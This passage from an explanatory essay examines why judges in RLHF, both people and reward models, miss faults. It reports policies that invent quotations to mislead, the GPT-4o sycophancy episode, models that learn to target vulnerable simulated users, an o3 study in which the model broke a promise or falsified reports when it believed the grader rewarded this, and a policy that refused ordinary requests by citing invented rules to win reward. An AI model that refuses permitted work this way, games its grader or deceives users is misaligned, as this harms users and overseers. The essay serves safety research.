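In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment. When they reran the reading task with the general reward model, their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then looked for the cause in the original code.

The human judges could consult the passage, but both reward models scored the policy using only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut the text to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened text still contained enough information to answer each question. GPT-4o classified it as insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation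 questions.

This left the policy with little to gain from reading carefully. It started at about 52% accuracy, and answering every answerable question correctly while guessing the rest would have raised that to only about 56% or 57%. It had much more to gain from better arguments, and a reward model without the passage could not check whether a quotation was real.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training, giving both the policy and the general reward model the full passage. The original policy, Llama 2, could not read such long texts, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also made the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. The reward model's scores rose too, so higher scores now accompanied higher accuracy.

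Because they had made several changes at once, they ran another test that kept the new model and instructions but removed the passage from the reward model's input and shortened the policy's copy again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the full text. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so either the new model or the new instructions had stopped the decline. They did not test the two separately.

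The new instructions also told the policy that a checker would compare its quotations with the passage, and told the reward model not to trust quotations that failed. This could matter because it directly discourages invented evidence, one of the main ways the original policy had misled people.

The re-examination also leaves open whether the policy became more convincing. Chandna and colleagues count a result as reward hacking only if the reward rises while accuracy falls. But a policy whose accuracy stays at 50% can still get better at defending its wrong answers, and the study had no human judges to detect this. The researchers also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although it had the same problem.

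They did not rerun the programming experiment either, but they found a milder version of the problem in it. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. Since most descriptions were complete, the programming result is probably more reliable than the reading results. It is also the only result that does not involve a learned reward model.

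According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limited information was deliberate, because people judging long texts have limited information too. The first author added that the judges in the earlier debate study had not seen the whole story either. The critics answered that those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations, and that the paper never mentioned the restriction.

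An appendix to the paper lists the inputs to the reward models and the policy, and leaves the passage out of both. But the policy saw part of the passage, so readers could not have learned from the list what each model saw.

The reply has some merit. A 5,000-token passage takes perhaps 15 minutes to read, and the human judges had three. But even in three minutes, a person with the passage can look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward models could not do. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to convince people when its reward model cannot check its claims. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary preference training, where developers would normally give the reward model the text the question is about.

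Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. They doubt that this experiment shows how often or how strongly models act on that incentive when developers train them on feedback from paid annotators.

### Missing information and missing competence

The answer is disputed, and depends on why a judge gets something wrong. A judge lacks information if they would reach the right verdict once they had the missing text, test result or time, and otherwise lacks competence.

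By this definition, the reading experiment was mostly about missing information. The reward models were not given the passage, and the human judges had too little time to read it. People who read the same passages without a time limit produced the gold labels, so a careful reader could do the task.

The policy also lacked information, which is a separate problem. A perfect judge could not have taught it to answer questions about pages it had never seen, but would not have rewarded it for inventing quotations from them.

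It is harder to say what the programming judges lacked. Given an hour instead of ten minutes, some might have tested a program on very large numbers or long lists, while others might still not have thought to. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare judges of different ability, so their results cannot show how much competence matters.

A judge who hasn't seen a relevant passage can give the same labels as one who can't follow the argument, but the remedies differ. Developers can show the first judge the passage, while the second needs training or expert help, or has to be replaced.

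Judges may also find it easier to notice that they lack information, and can then be more sceptical. Lang and colleagues discuss an extreme case, which they call unrealistic, in which the judge knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it. Such a judge's limited view would not distort the training objective. Even without observing anything, the judge could give correct feedback by working out how well the policy does on average.

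People can also sometimes tell when a task is beyond them. When training made the readers accept more wrong answers, they were often completely confident, but the programmers mostly said they were 75% confident. Wen and colleagues suspect the programmers knew the problems were hard. An ordinary preference label does not record such doubts, so a hesitant mistake counts as much as a confident one.

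The proposed experiment with human judges could separate lack of information from lack of competence if half of the skilled judges and half of the unskilled ones saw only part of the relevant material. Every reward model would see all of it, so any difference would come from the labels. If full information made the unskilled judges' labels as useful as the skilled judges', the main problem would have been lack of information, but if a large gap remained, it would have been lack of competence.

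### When users are the judges

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that may have contributed to its model's sycophancy, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations added to the effect. This early assessment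 did not measure how much each change contributed.

A new signal does not need much weight to change what a policy learns. Suppose that, compared with an honest answer, a flattering one scores 1 point lower on the main signal and 3 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings have a weight w and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer's advantage is

3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1

This becomes positive when w passes 25%, and training then switches from discouraging flattery to encouraging it. The numbers are invented, but they show how a signal that is useful on its own can change the overall direction of training.

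These users could judge whether they liked an answer, but when they clicked a button, they lacked information about how the advice would turn out. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Some users may also have lacked competence, for example if they could not tell that the model had endorsed a bad plan.

Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other evaluations also looked good, but none of its release checks specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

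The user test had the same weakness as the training signal. If users prefer flattery, training on their ratings and testing on their preferences will both favour a flattering model. Wen and colleagues likewise warn that rising approval in human evaluation can be mistaken for progress. OpenAI's experts noticed something that did not show up in the users' ratings, which is some evidence that competent judges help, although the experts did not explicitly identify the problem as sycophancy.

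In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when doing so earned good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

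Spot checks can easily miss this. If 2% of users are vulnerable and a developer reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users, there is about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that none of the 50 is vulnerable. The simulation shows that a model can learn to exploit a minority of judges even when most of them are hard to fool, but it does not show how often this happens with real users.

### Pleasing the grader

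A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or a set of automatic tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this strategy reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model behaves the same way as a model that shares the developers' aims unless it believes that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want.

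The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the preferences were reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how often each used the first style.

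The measure is

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when users prefer it

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The comparison needs a second party because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. In other versions, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law took the users' place. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might treat them as false or recognise the test.

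*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, applies this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model favored the grader more at later stages, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

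The researchers also tested whether honesty depended on what the model thought the grader rewarded. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. At an early stage of training, it broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 24% of the time if the documents reversed these preferences. At a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%. They saw a similar pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

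The late model broke the promise about as often before it read the documents, so the 87% doesn't show that they made it dishonest. Teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty had a larger effect and made it keep its word. Its honesty in the test therefore depended on what it believed about the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in a model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in one based on Kimi K2.5. They also trained three models, each to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of the four sets of tasks it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

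The researchers checked whether later stages of o3 had simply absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither adequately explained the trend. Still, the evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the stages they tested are not the model OpenAI released.

The study did not vary the grader's competence, so it cannot show whether incompetent judges make models more reward-seeking. But it suggests that a judge's ignorance can do harm in another way. A reward-seeking policy can exploit any weakness it learns about, even one that never came up in training, while a policy that has learned only a few tricks misleads the judge only where those tricks work.

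A more competent grader would leave fewer weaknesses for a model to exploit, but even a perfect grader might not remove reward-seeking. The behavior might appear only later, when the model had a weaker judge or believed nobody was checking.

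## How a reward model differs from the human judges it imitates

During training, a policy exploits the weaknesses of the reward model that scores it. These weaknesses can differ from those of the people whose choices the reward model learned to predict, so findings about what people overlook may not apply to reward models, and vice versa.

The usual evidence that a reward model resembles its human judges is how often they agree. In a 2022 study by Ouyang and colleagues, the contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who produced no training data agreed on 77.3%. The researchers also split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. A reward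 model therefore agreed with a contractor about as often as another contractor did.

### What agreement leaves out

A reward model can agree with human judges almost as often as they agree with each other and still judge less well than they do. Suppose that on every pair 84% of judges favour the same answer, and that they decide independently. Two judges then agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of pairs. A model that always gave the popular answer would match a randomly chosen judge 84% of the time, so a model that managed only 72% would be 12 percentage points below what is possible. But if judges are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they also agree 73% of the time, and no model could match a randomly chosen judge more often than that. We cannot tell from the agreement rates alone which case applies.

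Predicting a group's judgment can be easier than predicting one member's, because individual mistakes cancel out. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no harm in training and a few help, which is one reason a reward model's accuracy is often a poor predictor of the trained policy's performance. Measures that accounted for the harm from errors usually predicted performance better, though sometimes still weakly.

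### Knowledge, information and tools

A reward model starts with what its pretrained network has learned, which may include things its judges never knew. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), a review of research on reward models and automatic evaluation, concludes that in many cases these systems already outperform non-expert raters, and that only the best annotations can improve them further. The review cites three earlier papers for this claim but does not test it. If the claim is right, a reward model may catch faults that crowd workers miss.

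*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that results after RLHF also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family, a factor with no counterpart in human judges.

Human judges often have information that the reward model lacks. A judge may watch a program run before choosing, while the reward model gets only the request and the code, and has to predict from the code what the judge saw. (In the reading experiment, the reward models did not get the passage.) *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how hard it is to judge code without running it. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes pairs of short Python programs in which one passes a set of tests and the other fails, so anyone who could run the tests would get every pair right. Nine public reward models picked the right program in 44% to 74% of pairs, and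 six of the nine were below 60%.

Human judges can also ask questions or skip a task. Ouyang and colleagues answered their contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and told them to skip very unclear tasks. A standard reward model scores every output, including the kinds its judges skipped, and the score does not show whether the request was unclear or the subject unfamiliar. Developers can give a model judge tools for running code or looking things up, but a standard reward model bases its score only on the text it is given.

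### Time to think

A human judge can spend longer on a difficult program than on a greeting, but a standard reward model scores each output after a single reading and cannot go back to recheck a questionable step.

Model judges that write out their reasoning can spend longer on each output. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate the scores of a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as the gold judge. They measured agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. A judge with 8 billion parameters reached 79.9 when it wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning per output, 86.0 with about 200, and 89.3 with about 980. However, the extra agreement poorly predicted the results when the researchers used the judges to train a policy.

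### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge who prefers program A because program B stalls on long lists can give that reason, and a developer can test it. But a standard preference label records only that the judge chose A.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. Human experts took this to mean 100 characters and preferred the second of two responses, because the first exceeded the limit and never named the game. OpenAI's o3 made the same choice for mostly the same reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose the second response, but because it used emoji and its heading claimed that the advertisements were under 100 characters. Both verdicts count as correct, but a policy trained against o3-mini could learn to put that heading above advertisements of any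 length.

Wang and colleagues compared the reasons given by 19 models with those of human experts. Even the best models gave only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Training a judge on verdicts alone lowered this share, while also rewarding it for the right reasons raised the share from 25% to 37%. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also finds that models often choose the right response but give a flawed critique, though they rarely reach the right answer to a maths problem by invalid reasoning. A judge with a bad reason still picks the right response about half the time because a comparison has only two possible answers, while a maths problem has many.

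Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters for training in *R-Align*. They compared two model judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on three sets of preference pairs. The table shows each judge's accuracy and the share of its correct verdicts that came with wrong reasons.

| Test set | Qwen3-14B, accuracy | RRM-32B, accuracy | Qwen3-14B, wrong reasons | RRM-32B, wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
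| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were almost equally accurate as judges, but the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of maths, science, code and conversation, while the one trained against RRM-32B got much worse even though its reward kept rising. Across all the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy correlated with the policy's later performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of verdicts that were right for the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

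The contrast is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The study trained policies with only a few judges, and their accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lay between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote or compiled the reference reasons and decided which judgements matched them. A judge's written reasons may also differ from whatever produced its verdict, as is true of people. Still, developers can inspect a model judge's reasons, whereas a standard reward model gives none, so they have to use its scores to infer what it rewards.

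### One score for many judges

Suppose 54 out of 100 judges prefer an answer with technical jargon to a plain one. The best-fitting reward model scores the jargon answer only slightly higher, but it does so every time. Someone who uses the model to choose between the two will therefore always get the jargon answer, whereas a randomly chosen judge would pick it 54% of the time.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train four public reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, judges had preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to add jargon, vagueness, flattery, length or list formatting while changing as little else as possible, and had three people compare each pair. For jargon and for vagueness, the reward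 models' rankings differed from the majority's choice in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than guessing.

Merging votes into a score cannot explain all of this, because a score that only exaggerated the majority's preference would still agree with the majority. The rest may come from features that occur together. If answers with jargon also tend to be more detailed, judges who want detail produce labels that seem to favour jargon. In the rewritten pairs, which separate the two features, people mostly did not want the jargon.

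The reward models shared some human weaknesses. They preferred flattering answers about as often as people did, and both favored lists. Findings about people's taste for flattery may therefore apply to reward models, but findings about people's dislike of vague answers do not. The study had only 100 pairs for each feature, and all four reward models were trained on the same data. Adding training pairs in which the jargon-filled or vague answer loses reduced the models' average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%.

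### Millions of attempts at the same judge

A policy can try far more outputs on a reward model than it could on a person. Liu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, with at least 1,024 outputs per step, so the judge model scored more than 1.2 million outputs in a full run. A person who spent a minute on each would need about ten years of full-time work.

Choosing among as few as 32 answers can expose a reward model's mistakes. Frick and colleagues had reward models pick the best of up to 32 answers to the same question. A perfect judge would do better with more answers to choose from. But when the reward model InternLM2-7B chose among answers by Claude 3 Haiku, its average score over five subjects peaked at 56.5% and fell to 46.2% with all 32. The extra answers included more good ones, but also more that the reward model overrated.

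Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that a long search can find responses that a judge overrates. They trained policies on general requests, such as essays, whose quality no program can check. One judge had 14 billion parameters and gave scores without reasoning, while another had 4 billion and reasoned first. The larger judge's agreement with the gold judge was slightly higher, at 87.8 compared with 85.9. But policies trained against the larger judge over-optimised. Its scores for them approached the maximum while the gold judge's scores fell. When policies trained against the smaller judge, its scores and the gold judge's scores both rose.

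When the researchers read the outputs behind this apparent success for judges that reason, they found that a policy built on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them, and add text assuring the grader that the refusal was correct. It did this consistently in the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. The gold judge kept giving these outputs high scores even after the researchers had rewritten its instructions several times to warn against the trick. GPT-4.1, the judge in a public test of creative writing, also preferred the policy's outputs to those of a baseline model about 90% of the time, although a person who asked for an essay and got a refusal would probably not have been satisfied.

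The gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, presumably once the policy had learned the trick. A shorter run might have ended before this happened.

The smaller judge was trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the written reasoning, policies over-optimised in the usual way and the gold judge gave them low scores. Perhaps learning from the gold judge's reasoning also gave the smaller judge the same blind spots, so tricks that worked on the smaller judge also worked on the gold judge. If the same is true of people, a reward model that imitates human reasoning very closely could lead a policy to tricks that work on people, whereas people would catch tricks that work only on a crude imitation. This is a guess, because the experiment had no human judges in this role.

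A policy can probably exploit its reward model more easily than a spammer can exploit a spam filter, because the policy gets scores for a million drafts and the spammer does not. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, partly because it had found that policies may exploit them in large-scale training. Spam filters are still some reason for optimism, since they are also learned classifiers and are hard to get past.

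Human judges get tired and careless, but they also remember what they have seen. A judge who keeps reading the same odd excuse can become suspicious, warn the developers and mark it down from then on. A fixed reward model gives the same output the same score however often it appears. People do not always notice such problems, as the readers who accepted more wrong answers after training showed.

### The problem of the yardstick

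Determining whether a reward model judges better or worse than people requires correct verdicts that come from neither. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used a committee of eight high-scoring reward models as the standard for human labels. They classified more than 25% of the labels in a widely used Anthropic dataset as less reliable because at most three of the eight models agreed with the human judge.

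This is circular if the models have learned the same errors as the human judges. If most judges preferred tidy but slow programs and all eight reward models had learned the same preference, the committee would confirm the mistake.

As an outside check, Yeh and colleagues had three annotators relabel 160 of the pairs and explain their choices. The annotators agreed with the original label more often when more of the reward models did. Some of the original labels were plainly wrong. In one conversation, a user who already liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the judge had preferred the response that suggested board games again. A committee of reward models can catch an error like that. The check gives much less evidence about errors that the annotators, who were also human, would miss too. To test whether cleaning the data had helped, the researchers relied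 on another model, GPT-4, to compare the resulting models.

Agreement among models does not establish that their judgments are correct. When Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised, the two reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. Yet the language models in the test matched the human labels only about 70% to 74% of the time. Either the two reasoning models shared many errors or many of the human labels were wrong, and we cannot tell which from the models' agreement alone.

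Using the same people to train and test a model has a similar weakness, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people who labelled its training data.

Preference Proxy Evaluations measures agreement with human preferences and correctness separately. One part tests whether a reward model predicts 16,038 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The other tests whether it can pick out correct answers to questions in maths, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following, where a program can check the answer. Frick and colleagues also tested which part better predicts the results of training. They had nine reward models choose preference pairs from the same pool of 128,000 answers, and trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on each set. Visitors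 to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

Accuracy in predicting people's votes was the better predictor of the final ranking. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, when the researchers gave more weight to the categories where a reward model did badly. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

But the final ranking also came from votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. A reward model that shared the visitors' mistakes would predict their votes well and would train a model that they liked. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ranking for length and formatting, its correlation with vote prediction fell slightly while its correlation with correctness did not change, so some of vote prediction's advantage probably came from reward models and visitors preferring the same style. The experiment shows how to choose a reward model if the aim is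 to please those visitors, but it did not measure whether the trained models gave more correct answers.

The differences between the trained models were also small. The best would win about 55% of votes against the untrained Llama model, and four of the nine ranked slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error. The study covered only nine reward models and one training method, so a larger study could rank the predictors differently.

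### A fair comparison on the two programs

To compare people with a reward model properly, researchers could collect several hundred pairs like programs A and B, with different kinds of fault, and get the gold labels by running every program on inputs of the size the user has. Where no test can determine the right label, they could follow *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI agents that operate computers. Its annotators used the applications before they judged any recordings. Three of them labelled each recording independently and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. The process took about 800 hours.

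The person and the model judge need the same information, including how long the user's lists are. Either both can run the code or neither can, and both arrangements are worth testing. Equal time is harder to arrange, because a standard reward model needs only a fraction of a second, which is too short for a person to do anything useful. A person with ten minutes should therefore be compared with a model judge that can reason for ten minutes. The researchers would report the standard reward model's results separately, since it is the kind of judge usually used to train a policy.

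As in the proposed experiment with human judges, each judge would also try to solve the tasks, and the researchers would split the results by whether the judge succeeded. A standard reward model produces only scores, so the pretrained model it started from would have to attempt the tasks instead. Distinguishing 75% accuracy from 65% with reasonable confidence takes about 330 pairs in each group, and more if the groups are unequal.

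The retest could use a small search that treats the people and the reward model alike. For each of 50 tasks, both would pick the best of 32 programs, for a total of 1,600 programs, which a small team could read. Running the chosen programs would show whose choices get worse as the number of candidates grows. Training a policy against the reward model for a million steps would make the comparison unfair, because nobody would have tried to fool the people.

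Finally, the researchers would train a policy fully against the reward model, collect new pairs of programs from it, and score the reward model's and the people's judgments of these pairs against new gold labels. If the reward model's accuracy fell and the people's did not, training would have exposed weaknesses that only the reward model has, and new labels from the same people could correct them. If both fell by the same amount, the people would be missing the new faults too, and more of their labels would not help.
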